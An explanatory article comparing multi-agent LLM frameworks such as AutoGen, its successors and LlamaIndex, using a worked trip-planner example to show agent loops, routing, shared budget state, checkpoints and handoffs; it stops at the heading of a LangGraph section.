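# Multi-agent LLM frameworks: what AutoGen, LlamaIndex and their successors offer, and what they lack for orchestration and coordination

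## What is a multi-agent LLM framework?

A multi-agent LLM framework is a library for building software in which several agents, each built around a large language model (LLM), share a task. Well-known examples are AutoGen (2023), its successor Microsoft Agent Framework, LlamaIndex, LangGraph and CrewAI. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) describes such libraries as toolkits that save developers from rebuilding the same basic components for every project. Building a small system without a framework is the easiest way to see what those components are.

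Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) use a trip planner to compare frameworks in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*. In their example, a user wants to travel from Boston to New York for four days on 500 dollars. Four agents handle the request: a planner, a flight agent, a hotel agent and a budget checker. Their tools are a web search and a calculator.

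### From a model call to an agent

The smallest unit is a single model call. A program sends the model a prompt, which is all the text it has to work from (instructions, the question, any documents), and the model returns more text. Models process and generate text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for the model, which was released in September 2026.

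The prompt and reply together must fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists Claude Fable 5.2's window as a million tokens, which would be roughly 2,500 pages.

Without tools, an LLM can write a paragraph about flights to New York but cannot look up a flight. A tool is an ordinary function, such as a web search, a calculator or a booking system, that the developer offers to the model with a description of what it does and what inputs it takes. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a tool would help, the model starts a tool call by replying with a structured request that contains the tool's name and inputs.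 The developer's program (or, for a few tools, the provider's servers) then runs the function and completes the call by returning the result to the model in the next prompt.

One tool call is rarely enough. The flight agent may find that the morning fares are too high and need to search again for the evening. So the program works in a loop. It sends the prompt, runs any tool the model requests, adds the result and sends everything again, stopping when a reply requests no tool. A model in such a loop, with instructions, tools and some memory, is an agent. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, defines agents in much the same way. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires more. Under its definition, an agent must initiate actions, plan, and correct itself by reflection,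 and a model that only calls functions when prompted is less than an agent. The looser definition is more useful for understanding frameworks, because the library runs the loop however capable the model is.

The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt in the loop contains the whole history so far. If each turn adds *t* tokens, then *k* turns send *t* + 2*t* + … + *kt* = *t* · *k*(*k* + 1)/2 tokens of input. Ten turns of 1,000 tokens therefore send 55,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for a single pass over the same text. At the price above, that costs 55 cents instead of 10, before any discount for cached text.

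### Four agents without a framework

A second agent joins the system when the program copies the first agent's output into the second agent's prompt. At this level there is nothing more to it. The hotel agent has the flight times because a line of code put them there. In outline, the whole trip planner looks like this:

```
function run_agent(instructions, tools, task):
    history = instructions + task
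    repeat at most 10 times:
        reply = call_model(history, tools)   # try again if the call fails
        write reply to the log
        history = history + reply
        if reply asks for no tool: return reply
        history = history + run_tool(reply)
    stop with an error

plan   = run_agent(PLANNER, none, request)
flight = run_agent(FLIGHT, search, plan)
hotel  = run_agent(HOTEL, search, plan + flight)
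check  = run_agent(BUDGET, calculator, plan + flight + hotel)
```

The upper block contains the loop and the code that supports it. This code has to keep the history and retry when the provider's server times out or the model returns something the program cannot read. It also has to keep a log so that, when the final itinerary is wrong, the developer can find out which of the four agents made the mistake and what input it was given.

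The limit of ten turns prevents agents from looping endlessly. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system that also had four agents but no such limit. In late 2025, two of them fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop went on for eleven days, and the team noticed it when the bill arrived for $47,000.

The last four lines handle routing, which means deciding which agent acts next and what it reads. The order here is fixed, which no longer works once the budget checker rejects the plan, because the program then needs a way to choose whether the flight agent or the hotel agent tries again. The developer can write a rule for this into the program, or let the planner name the next agent and have the program call it. Either option requires more code, including a guard against endless loops.

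### What a framework takes over

Frameworks provide nearly all of this ready-made, including the loop. In Microsoft Agent Framework, according to Microsoft's documentation, a session object holds the history and built-in telemetry does the logging. LangGraph saves a run's state as it goes, according to LangChain's *LangGraph overview*, so that after a crash the run resumes where it left off. AutoGen has retry logic, according to *Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025). All eight frameworks that Ye and Tan compared have turn limits, timeouts and some means of observing a run.

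The libraries differ most in routing, and Orogat and colleagues sort them by who controls the next step. In LangGraph, the developer controls it by drawing a workflow graph in advance. The graph's nodes are agents or functions, and its edges determine where outputs go. In CrewAI and AutoGen, the agents control it, so the planner would hand work to the flight agent while the program is running. In a small family of simulation libraries, such as Concordia, a simulated environment decides. Orogat and colleagues also formally define a framework as a tuple ({*a*ᵢ}, *O*, *C*, *E*), where the *a*ᵢ are the agents, *O* is the orchestration logic, *C* specifies which agents can communicate, and *E* is an environment they share.

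People often use the word "framework" more loosely than that definition suggests. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, now distinguishes three categories: frameworks supply abstractions such as the agent loop, runtimes keep long jobs running, and harnesses come with built-in tools and prompts. By these definitions, LlamaIndex and CrewAI are frameworks and LangGraph is a runtime. Research papers usually call all of these products frameworks.

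A single agent may not need a framework at all, since model providers now ship the loop themselves. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, for example, points developers to a tool runner in the company's SDK that executes the tools and returns the results automatically. In their guide, Schluntz and Zhang advised starting with direct model calls, because frameworks add layers that can hide the actual prompts and replies and so make errors harder to trace. They also reported that the most successful teams they had worked with used simple patterns instead of complex frameworks. That report is two years old and is a model vendor's account of its own customers, without counts. Still, Microsoft gives similar advice about its own product, telling developers to write an ordinary function if one can handle the task.

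Developers have to do some of the work themselves whichever library they use. LangGraph, according to its documentation, does not abstract prompts or architecture, so a developer still has to decide whether to have a hotel agent and write its instructions.

### Orchestration and coordination

Orchestration means deciding which agent or step runs next and with what input, such as running a hotel agent after a flight agent. Coordination means managing the dependencies between agents' work, such as keeping both agents' combined spending within one 500-dollar budget. The idea of coordination is much older than language models. In 1994, Malone and Crowston defined it in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* as "managing dependencies between activities", and money is their first example of a limited resource that several activities share.

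Suppose the flight agent picks a fare of 320 dollars. If the hotel agent runs at the same time to reduce the traveller's wait, it also starts from the full 500 dollars, so a 240-dollar stay looks affordable even though it brings the total to 560. Running the two in order helps, because the hotel agent's prompt then contains the fare and the model can work out that 180 dollars remain. But 180 dollars may not buy a room for the whole stay. The trip would then need a cheaper flight, but the flight agent has already finished, so the plan still fails. The budget checker will catch the problem, which helps if nobody has paid for the flight yet.

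A proper fix needs a place to store the remaining budget and a rule for spending it. The budget can be kept in shared state, which is data outside the transcript that several agents or steps can read and write. Here it is one variable holding the dollars left. Every purchase goes through a function that checks the price against that variable and subtracts it in the same step, so that two agents cannot spend the same money. For the rule, Malone and Crowston list several ways of managing a shared resource. The agents could spend on a first-come, first-served basis or bid for the money. The developer could split it beforehand, say $300 for the flight and $200 for the hotel, or the planner could approve or reject each purchase, as a manager would. Setting the order in which the agents run does not provide any of these rules.

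Ye and Tan tie their work to this tradition. They compared eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and LlamaIndex, and found none that requires the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents to total no more than its own. Their table calls for some caution, since the row left blank for every framework is named after their own proposal. The underlying point is harder to dismiss, because limiting each agent does not hold the group to a shared budget. Seven of the eight frameworks have built-in token limits and LangGraph has them in part, but two agents capped at 500 tokens each can still use 1,000 between them.

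The literature does not distinguish orchestration from coordination consistently. Malone and Crowston count sequencing as a way to coordinate, so they would also call "hotel after flight" coordination. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines orchestration as the global coordination structure of a system and reserves "routing" for the choice of who acts next. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put message flow, decision rights and timing into a single "coordination layer". The narrower usage is useful because a library can do one job well without doing the other at all. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction, observing that developers must decide both who performs a subtask and how the model's choices interact with scheduling and shared resources.

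### Four criticisms

Four complaints about these frameworks recur in the research literature, and the trip planner is enough to illustrate each.

Agents exchange mostly text. The flight agent may report "around 320, bags extra", and the hotel agent's model has to turn that into a number. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that messages between agents are natural-language strings without formal types, so a system can expect only that they will usually have approximately the right form. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* that LLMs are not inherently designed or trained to communicate with one another.

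The 500-dollar problem is an example of another complaint, that frameworks leave coordination to the developer. Derouiche and colleagues called the available coordination protocols "often inadequate". *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) makes the same objection to agent messaging standards, which deliver messages reliably but have no way to pool information or bring a group to agreement.

Discovery is also a problem. If another company runs a better hotel agent, the trip planner can't find it unless the developer already knows of it and has added it to the code. Derouiche and colleagues found that in many systems the developer had to define all interactions between agents in advance. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributed the discovery problem to fixed lists of tools and the lack of a standard way for an agent to advertise what it can do.

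The last complaint is that these systems optimise little beyond task accuracy. A traveller cares whether the itinerary is correct, but whoever runs the planner also cares how much the planner costs to run and how long it takes. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) argues that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen focus on giving programmers convenient abstractions and do not address which hardware should run each task, a choice that affects cost and speed.

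Critics first raised all four complaints against the frameworks of 2023 to 2025, and some of what they criticized has since changed. Microsoft's successor to AutoGen has type-safe routing, in which the program defines the form of a message. On discovery, *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) reports that two open protocols now cover most agent communication. However, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov were still complaining about untyped text in May 2026.

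## How does AutoGen run a group of agents, and what has replaced it?

AutoGen runs a group of agents as a conversation. An agent acts when it receives a message, and its reply triggers the next agent. Wu, Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, presented this design as an open-source library in *AutoGen* (2023). Microsoft has since rewritten the library, stopped adding to it and released a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, in which developers can define the route between agents in advance.

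### Agents that reply to messages

The basic unit of AutoGen's 2023 design is the conversable agent, which can receive and send messages and keeps a record of them. A language model, a person or an ordinary program may write its replies. AutoGen therefore uses the word "agent" more broadly than usual, since a conversable agent may contain no model.

AutoGen comes with two ready-made agents. The assistant agent is a language model with general instructions for solving problems by writing code. The user proxy agent stands in for the user. It can ask a person for input, and if the person gives none, it runs any code in the last message and sends back the output.

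The two agents exchange messages through a mechanism called auto-reply. When an agent receives a message, its reply function runs automatically and the result goes back to the sender, unless a stopping condition is met. If a user asks for the total cost of a 320-dollar flight and three hotel nights at 80 dollars each, the user proxy passes the question to the assistant, which replies with a short Python program. That reply triggers the user proxy, which runs the program and sends back 560. The assistant then writes the answer and adds the word TERMINATE, which its default instructions require when a task is complete, and the run stops. The developer can also cap the number of automatic replies, but doesn't have to write code to decide whose turn it is, because each agent can only reply to the other.

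This pair, running on GPT-4, solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. The second agent ran Python, though, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a second agent from the benefit of running code.

Wu and colleagues also tested AutoGen on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulated home. A two-agent system completed 54% of the tasks on average. It often got stuck, for instance by confusing finding an object with picking it up. After reading the failures, the researchers added a third agent to state rules such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it." It did so at the start of the task and whenever the assistant agent proposed the same action three times in a row. Success rose to 69%. The researchers did not try giving the same hints to the original pair, so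 the hints may explain more of the gain than the third agent does.

### A group chat about the trip

With three or more agents, replying to the sender doesn't determine who should act next, so AutoGen uses a group chat with a manager. The manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to all the others, so every agent reads the same transcript.

By default, a language model selects the next speaker. The prompt, given in Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat* reference page for version 0.2, tells the model that it is in a role play game, describes the available roles, shows the conversation and asks for the name of the next role. If the answer names several agents or none, the program asks again, up to two more times by default, with rules for settling the ambiguity. If the model still has not named exactly one agent, the turn goes to the next agent in the list.

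The trip from Boston to New York on 500 dollars could go like this:

| Turn | Speaker selected | What the speaker reads | What the speaker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The request | A plan to fly on Friday, stay three nights and return on Monday |
| 2 | Flight agent | The request and the plan | A return flight for $320 |
| 3 | Hotel agent | The request, the plan and the flight | A room for $240, the cheapest it can find, though only $180 remains |
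| 4 | Budget checker | All four messages so far | A total of $560, which is $60 too much |
| 5 | Flight agent | All five messages so far | An evening flight for $250 |
| 6 | Budget checker | All six messages so far | A new total of $490, its approval and the word TERMINATE |

Each agent also has its own instructions, which the others do not receive. The table leaves out the searches, which can take separate turns in version 0.2. When an agent proposes a function call, by default the manager then considers only agents that can run it.

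Turn 5 best shows the advantage of this design. The selecting model sent the rejected plan back to the flight agent, though no code required it to, because the transcript showed that the hotel agent had already offered its cheapest room. But the code doesn't require turn 4 either, so the model could have skipped the budget checker and let the planner announce a 560-dollar itinerary. If the model had failed to name an agent after turn 4, the turn would have gone to the next agent in the list, whether or not that agent could lower the cost.

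The run in the table ends because the program detects the word TERMINATE. It would also end if it reached the maximum number of rounds, which the developer sets.

By default, AutoGen had a model choose which agent spoke next. Developers could replace that model with a fixed rotation, a random choice, a person or their own function, which could also end the chat. They could also restrict which agents could follow which, for example by allowing only the budget checker to speak after the hotel agent.

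The manager also converts each message to a string before adding it to the transcript. The hotel agent therefore receives the fare as text, even if it was a number in the search result. Because every speaker reads the whole transcript, later turns use more tokens than earlier ones.

The 2023 paper gives little evidence for letting a model choose the next speaker. Wu and colleagues wrote 12 tasks by hand and compared a two-agent chat with a group of four: a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. They also tested the group with a selection prompt that omitted the role play.

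| Tasks solved, out of 12 | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, plainer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

A lead of one to three tasks out of 12 could easily be chance. The result on stopping is more convincing, because the two-agent chat failed to end properly on nine tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and on three with GPT-4, while the group chats always ended. In the paper's own figures for GPT-4, the role-play prompt needed an average of 4.5 model calls and the plainer prompt needed 4, although the paper claims that the role-play prompt needed fewer.

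The AutoGen paper lists as open questions which tasks benefit from several agents and which arrangement is most cost-effective for a given task. It also warns that larger systems could become difficult to log and adjust.

### The 2025 rewrite

Microsoft announced a complete redesign of AutoGen in January 2025. According to the announcement, *AutoGen v0.4*, users had struggled with an inefficient programming interface, a constraining architecture, and limited ways to debug a run or intervene in it.

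Microsoft (2025) called the core of the new version an event-driven actor framework. An actor is an independent part of a program that has private data and interacts with other parts only by sending and receiving messages. The arrival of a message is an event that triggers the actor's handler for that kind of message. The handler may update the actor's data and send more messages. A runtime delivers the messages, so the sender can do other work instead of waiting for an answer.

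In the trip planner, the flight agent and the hotel agent could both subscribe to messages containing a plan. When the planner publishes one, both start searching at the same time, whereas in a group chat only one agent speaks at a time. Because actors share no memory, they can also run in separate processes or be written in different programming languages. Microsoft supported Python and .NET, and offered an experimental runtime that spread agents across several machines.

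AutoGen kept group chat in AgentChat, a simpler layer above the core. `RoundRobinGroupChat` gave agents turns in a fixed order. `SelectorGroupChat` again had a model choose the next speaker from the conversation and the agents' descriptions, then checked that the model had picked exactly one participant. In its guide to migrating away from AutoGen, Microsoft later judged that the core was too complex for most users, that AgentChat could be too limiting, and that combining the two made programs even more complicated. Microsoft had a reason to be harsh because it was promoting a replacement, but it was also criticizing its own work.

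### The AG2 fork

The project split before version 0.4 came out. On 11 November 2024, AG2 announced itself as a new organization for developing AutoGen under open governance. AG2 is a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of the same code. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of the paper's authors, administer it.

AG2 presents itself as the continuation of AutoGen led by its original creators. Gagan Bansal, the paper's second author, objected to such wording in a comment on DEV Community, a site for programmers. He preferred to say that part of the team had split off, because many other Microsoft researchers and interns had also worked on AutoGen.

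AG2 kept the conversable agent and the group chat long after Microsoft had redesigned them, but it has now replaced them too. According to AG2's *Release History*, the old code continues as AG2 Classic, which receives only critical and security fixes, while version 1.0 is a new framework. In that framework, agents register with a central hub and talk over typed channels, and a channel's type sets its rules. For example, a consulting channel allows one question and one reply, a discussion channel has agents speak in rotation, and a workflow channel follows a graph of permitted transitions. AG2 names the workflow channel as the nearest equivalent of the old group chat, so AutoGen's other successor has also moved towards routes that developers declare in advance.

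### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft had a second agent library, Semantic Kernel, with stable interfaces and connections to business software. Microsoft said developers kept asking for both libraries in one, and in October 2025 it released Microsoft Agent Framework as a public preview.

When AutoGen and Semantic Kernel went into maintenance mode, Microsoft told VentureBeat that both would continue to receive bug fixes and security patches but no new features. The project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, now carries a notice that the community manages AutoGen and that new users should start with the successor.

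Microsoft published a release candidate on 19 February 2026, with the features planned for version 1.0 complete. It released version 1.0 for Python and .NET on 3 April and committed to long-term support. Over the summer, the option to write workflows in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, also reached version 1.0. This lets a team review the route without reading the program.

Two later updates concern how these systems connect to users. *Introducing agent and workflow channels* (van Valkenburg, 26 August 2026) presented Python packages that make the same agent or workflow available through several interfaces, such as the messaging app Telegram. *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 24 September 2026) described longer-term memory and better support for interactive applications, which for Python included resuming interrupted workflows and tracking approvals.

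### The same trip as a workflow

In the successor, the developer defines a workflow graph, as in LangGraph. Microsoft calls the nodes executors, and each can be an agent, a function or a smaller workflow. An agent in a workflow reads only what arrives along its edges, rather than everything the group has written.

The developer can attach a condition to an edge. An example in Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration*, a training page, happens to be about travel: if no hotel rooms are available, the workflow branches to an executor that suggests other dates or places. One executor can also send to several others at once, which is fan-out, and several can send to one, which is fan-in. The trip planner might have these edges:

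```
planner        -> flight, hotel    # fan-out: both receive the plan
flight, hotel  -> budget           # fan-in: wait for both prices
budget         -> approval         # if total <= 500
budget         -> planner          # if total > 500 and tries < 3
budget         -> give_up          # otherwise
approval       -> book             # if the traveller agrees
```

Before running the graph, the framework checks that each executor can accept the type of message its neighbour sends and that every executor is reachable from the start, according to Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution*. If the budget function expects a price as a number and the developer has connected it to an executor that sends an image, the error appears at this stage.

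The workflow then runs in rounds called supersteps. In each one, the framework collects the waiting messages, delivers them along the edges and runs all the receiving executors at the same time. It starts the next superstep only when all of them have finished, a wait called the synchronization barrier.

For the trip, the planner runs in the first superstep. The flight and hotel agents search in parallel in the second and return prices of 320 and 240 dollars. In the third, the budget function adds these up to 560 dollars and sends the plan back to the planner. The planner asks for a cheaper flight, both agents search again, and the new total is 490 dollars, so this time the message goes to approval.

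The plan goes back to the planner instead of straight to the flight agent because of how fan-in works. codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework*, a third-party guide, explains that the target of a fan-in edge waits for all its sources. If only the flight agent searched again, the budget function would wait for a hotel price that never arrived. The developer gains control over the route but can now make the workflow get stuck in this way, which cannot happen in a group chat.

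At the approval step, the workflow sends a request to the traveller and pauses. The answer may take a day, and the server may restart in the meantime, so the framework can save a checkpoint at the end of each superstep. The checkpoint contains the executors' data, any shared state, the undelivered messages and the position in the graph. After a restart, the workflow resumes from the checkpoint and sends the pending request again.

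AutoGen's user proxy could ask for human input from the beginning, and Microsoft listed saving and restoring a task's progress as a feature when it announced version 0.4. Microsoft therefore overstates the difference when it lists pausing for a person and saving checkpoints among the things that AutoGen's teams lacked. The successor's advantage is that it handles the pause, the saved state and the unanswered request with one mechanism.

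With this graph, the developer makes several decisions that a model made in the group chat:

| Decision | Group chat with default settings | Workflow above |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts next | A model picks from the list of agents | The edges determine it |
| Whether anyone checks the budget | Only if the model picks the checker | Always, before approval |
| Whether the total is within budget | The checker's model judges | A function compares two numbers |
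| What each agent reads | The whole transcript | The messages sent to it |
| When to stop | An agent writes TERMINATE, or the rounds run out | The graph reaches an end, or the third try fails |
| Which flight to offer | The flight agent's model | The flight agent's model |

The last row is the same in both columns because an agent inside a workflow still runs its own loop and chooses its own tool calls. Microsoft describes the choice as a spectrum, from a single agent that picks every step to a graph with no model, and expects most applications to fall in between.

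Supersteps can make a fast branch wait for a slow one. If the hotel branch had three quick steps and the flight search took a minute, the second hotel step could not start until the flight search finished, because both branches wait at the same barrier. Microsoft suggests merging the quick steps into one executor, which avoids the delay but makes the graph less informative.

Microsoft also advertises deterministic execution, meaning the same input always produces the same order of steps. That can hold only as long as the agents' replies stay the same. If the flight agent finds a $250 fare on one run and a $320 fare on the next, the budget function will send its output along different edges.

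### Which group-chat patterns survive

Developers who liked the old approach can still use it. Version 1.0 has stable, ready-made versions of five arrangements, which Microsoft calls orchestration patterns:

- In the sequential pattern, agents work one after another, each building on the previous output.
- In the concurrent pattern, they work in parallel on the same input.
- In the handoff pattern, the active agent decides when to pass control to another.
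- In a group chat, they take turns in a shared conversation.
- In Magentic, a manager agent plans the task and directs specialists. The developer can limit how many rounds it takes, how often it may stall and how often it may start over.

A copy of the migration guide on Mintlify, a documentation host, matches AutoGen's `SelectorGroupChat` to the new group chat. An older copy, from March 2026, listed model-driven speaker selection and handoffs as future work, but both were in version 1.0 a month later.

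`RoundRobinGroupChat` has a less exact replacement. The guide maps it to the sequential pattern, which goes through the agents once, whereas a round-robin chat could keep cycling through them until a stopping condition was met. Writer and reviewer agents that used to exchange drafts for ten messages now need a group chat or a loop in the graph.

All five patterns support checkpoints and human approval. A model can still choose the next speaker, as it did in 2023, but the workflow can now return to a saved state if the choice is a bad one.

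### Which criticisms the successor answers

The successor deals best with the complaint about routing. A developer can now guarantee that the budget check happens and see in the graph why it happened.

Typed edges only partly answer the complaint that agents exchange text. They let the flight agent's executor send a price as a number, but someone has to write the code that turns the model's reply into one. If the declared type is a string, the type check guarantees only that a string will arrive. In Microsoft's own migration examples, the AutoGen version sends a draft to the editor if the reviewer's message contains the word "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would also pass. The version for the new framework looks for a message that starts with "approve:". That is safer, but the type check still cannot enforce the prefix, because it is part of a string.

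Most of the coordination problem remains. The workflow engine offers shared state and rules out conflicts between supersteps. But the flight and hotel agents run within the same superstep, so they can still overspend their shared 500 dollars unless the developer writes a rule for dividing the money. In the August update, van Valkenburg likewise leaves identity, authorization and concurrency control to the application when several interfaces share one conversation.

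AutoGen's experimental runtime could spread actors across machines, but its successor could not do this at first. According to the March 2026 migration guide, the successor ran a workflow within a single process, and distributed execution was only planned. The successor's support for A2A can link agents on different servers, but each then runs as a separate service instead of as part of one workflow.

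The framework also does not choose the graph. The feature list in Microsoft's announcement of version 1.0 includes no tool that searches for a cheaper or faster arrangement of agents. Developers still have to find out by trial and error which arrangement is the most cost-effective for a given task, a question that Wu and colleagues left open in 2023.

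## How do LlamaIndex agents and the other current frameworks share out work?

One agent can give work to another in two main ways. In a handoff, it passes control of the task to the second agent, which may answer the user directly. Alternatively, it calls the second agent as a tool, receives the result and keeps control. LlamaIndex, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit have built-in support for both. CrewAI relies mainly on tool calls, and LangGraph lets the developer build either method in a graph.

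### LlamaIndex Workflows

LlamaIndex is an open-source library best known for connecting models to documents. Its agents run on an engine called Workflows, which LlamaIndex's *Overview* now presents mainly as a way to build agents that parse, classify and extract data from documents. LlamaIndex released version 2.0 of the engine in August 2025, and the engine had reached version 2.17.1 by March 2026.

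A workflow consists of steps, which are ordinary functions, and events, which are pieces of data with a declared type. According to LlamaIndex's *Introduction*, a step receives an event, does some work and returns another event, which triggers the next step that accepts that type. A run begins with a `StartEvent` and ends when a step returns a `StopEvent`. For the trip from Boston to New York, the budget check could be a step like this:

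```python
@step
async def check_budget(self, ev: PricesFound) -> NeedsCheaperFlight | StopEvent:
    if ev.flight + ev.hotel > 500:
        return NeedsCheaperFlight(limit=500 - ev.hotel, hotel=ev.hotel)
    return StopEvent(result=ev)
```

The developer defines two events, `PricesFound` and `NeedsCheaperFlight`, with prices as whole numbers. If the flight costs 320 dollars and the hotel 240, the step returns `NeedsCheaperFlight` with a limit of 260. A flight step that accepts this event searches again and returns a new `PricesFound`. The hotel agent doesn't need to search again, because the event includes the hotel price.

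The workflow here branches with an `if` statement and loops because an earlier step accepts the event. To run work in parallel, a step returns a list of events, and a later step that accepts a list waits for all the results.

LlamaIndex previously used directed acyclic graphs, which have no loops. Developers had to encode branches and repetition in the edges, which made the programs hard to read. In the newer event-based design, no single place in the code contains the whole route, so a reader has to match event types across functions to follow it. LlamaIndex can draw a diagram from the declared types, and before a run it checks that every event has a step that produces it and a step that accepts it. The check doesn't cover events that a step sends dynamically, outside its declared return type, so the developer may have to switch part of it off.

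With typed events, as with typed edges in Microsoft Agent Framework, something still has to turn the flight agent's reply into a number. LlamaIndex's *Agent Workflows*, a guide to the TypeScript version, describes a partial remedy in which the developer supplies a schema and the agent returns data in that form alongside its written answer. In the guide's example, a weather agent returns a temperature of 72, a humidity of 50 and a wind speed of 10 as separate numbers. The remedy is only partial because the model still has to put the right number in each field.

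### Shared state and saved runs

Every LlamaIndex run has a context object with a store for data that several steps need. Steps that run in parallel can corrupt this data. Suppose the store holds a remaining budget of 500 dollars, and the flight and hotel steps both read that figure before either writes. The flight step subtracts 320 and writes 180, then the hotel step subtracts 240 and writes 260. The store now shows 260 dollars left, although the agents have spent 560.

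LlamaIndex's *Managing State* describes a lock, `edit_state()`, that prevents this. While one step holds the lock, no other step can edit the store, so the second agent sees the true balance and a spending rule, which the developer has to write, can refuse the purchase. LlamaIndex recommends keeping model calls and searches outside the lock so they don't hold up other steps.

By default, a run's state disappears when the run ends. To keep it, the developer saves a snapshot of the store and the undelivered events, and can load it later in a different process. LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* notes that the engine has no built-in checkpointer, so the developer writes a short loop that takes a snapshot whenever a step finishes. A plugin for DBOS, a system that logs each step to a database, can replace this loop.

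LlamaIndex illustrates recovery with a batch of 100 items, eight of them in progress at a time. If the process crashes after 60 are finished, the resumed run keeps those 60 results and repeats at most the eight that were in progress. Repeating work wastes a little computing time when processing documents, but it could be expensive when booking travel. If the program crashes after the airline has charged the traveller but before the booking step has finished, the step runs again and may buy a second ticket. The booking function therefore has to check for an existing reservation before buying a ticket.

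### A handoff in AgentWorkflow

LlamaIndex documents three ways to combine agents on this engine. The one that needs the least code is AgentWorkflow, which appeared in January 2025. The developer gives each agent a name, a description, instructions, tools and a list of the agents it may hand off to, and names the agent that starts. The following sketch leaves out the two search functions:

```python
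async def choose(ctx: Context, item: str, price: int) -> str:
    """Record a price for 'flight' or 'hotel' if the budget allows it."""
    async with ctx.store.edit_state() as store:
        chosen = store["state"]
        others = sum(p for name, p in chosen.items() if name != item)
        if others + price > 500:
            return f"Rejected: only ${500 - others} is available."
        chosen[item] = price
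    return f"Recorded {item} at ${price}."
```

flight_agent = FunctionAgent(
    name="FlightAgent",
    description="Finds and chooses flights.",
    system_prompt="Choose a return flight, then hand off to HotelAgent.",
    llm=llm,
    tools=[search_flights, choose],
    can_handoff_to=["HotelAgent"],
)
hotel_agent = FunctionAgent(
    name="HotelAgent",
    description="Finds and chooses hotel rooms.",
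    system_prompt="Choose a room and present the trip. If no room fits "
                  "the budget, ask FlightAgent for a cheaper flight.",
    llm=llm,
    tools=[search_hotels, choose],
    can_handoff_to=["FlightAgent"],
)
trip = AgentWorkflow(
    agents=[flight_agent, hotel_agent],
    root_agent="FlightAgent",
    initial_state={"flight": 0, "hotel": 0},
)
answer = await trip.run(user_msg="Boston to New York, four days, $500")
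```

A run might go as follows:

1. AgentWorkflow gives the user's message to the flight agent.
2. The flight agent searches, picks a 320-dollar fare and calls `choose`, which records it.
3. The flight agent hands off to the hotel agent, which is on its list.
4. The hotel agent finds nothing cheaper than 240 dollars and calls `choose`. The total would be 560, so the function rejects the room and reports that 180 dollars is available.
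5. The hotel agent hands the task back to the flight agent.
6. The flight agent finds an evening flight for 250 dollars, and `choose` replaces the old fare with the new one.
7. The flight agent hands off again. The hotel agent chooses the same 240-dollar room, and this time `choose` accepts it, for a total of 490.
8. The hotel agent presents the trip to the user, and the run ends.

The active agent's model decides each handoff. The lists limit which agents can receive control, but they don't require a handoff. At step 5 the hotel agent could have told the user that no room was available, since the active agent may return to the user at any point. The budget limit is firmer because `choose` will not record a total above 500 dollars, whatever handoffs the agents make. A separate booking tool could still make a booking without checking that record.

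LlamaIndex's guide to these patterns does not specify how much of the earlier conversation the receiving agent reads. At step 6, a flight agent that doesn't know why the task came back may pick the 320-dollar fare again. A careful developer would also record the rejected price in the store, which tools in both agents can read, and have the flight search return only cheaper fares.

In LlamaIndex's *Introducing AgentWorkflow* (2025), a tool requests human approval by sending an event, then waits for another event containing the person's answer. A tool that books the trip could do this just before paying.

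### An orchestrator or a written plan

In LlamaIndex's second pattern, one agent, the orchestrator, is in charge. The developer wraps each specialist in a function and gives these functions to the orchestrator as tools. The orchestrator's model chooses which one to call next. Control always returns to the orchestrator, so the specialists need no handoff lists.

Here the developer controls exactly what a specialist reads, because the wrapper function builds its prompt. In LlamaIndex's example, a team of agents researches, writes and reviews a report. The research wrapper passes on the orchestrator's prompt, while the writing wrapper builds its own from the notes and feedback in the store. A hotel wrapper could likewise add the remaining budget from the store, so the hotel agent would get the correct figure even if the orchestrator left it out.

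The wrapper also has to interpret the agent's reply. In LlamaIndex's example, the writing agent must put its report between two tags, which the wrapper finds with a text pattern. If the model leaves the tags out, the code raises an error, so a developer who copies the example would need to add a retry.

In the third pattern, the developer writes the planner. The developer's code prompts a model for a complete plan in a fixed format such as XML, with an agent and a message for each step. The code runs the agents in order, then sends the model the updated state to check whether more steps are necessary. The code can inspect the plan before running any agent, so it could reject a trip plan that books a flight before the budget check.

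Writing a planner requires the most work, since the developer supplies the prompt, the plan format, the code that reads the plan and the loop that runs it. That code also determines what each agent reads. In LlamaIndex's example, the code again ignores the plan's message to the writing agent and uses the store instead. LlamaIndex advises developers to begin with AgentWorkflow, move to an orchestrator when they need more control over the order, and write a planner only if neither can express what they need.

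### LangGraph: a graph over shared state

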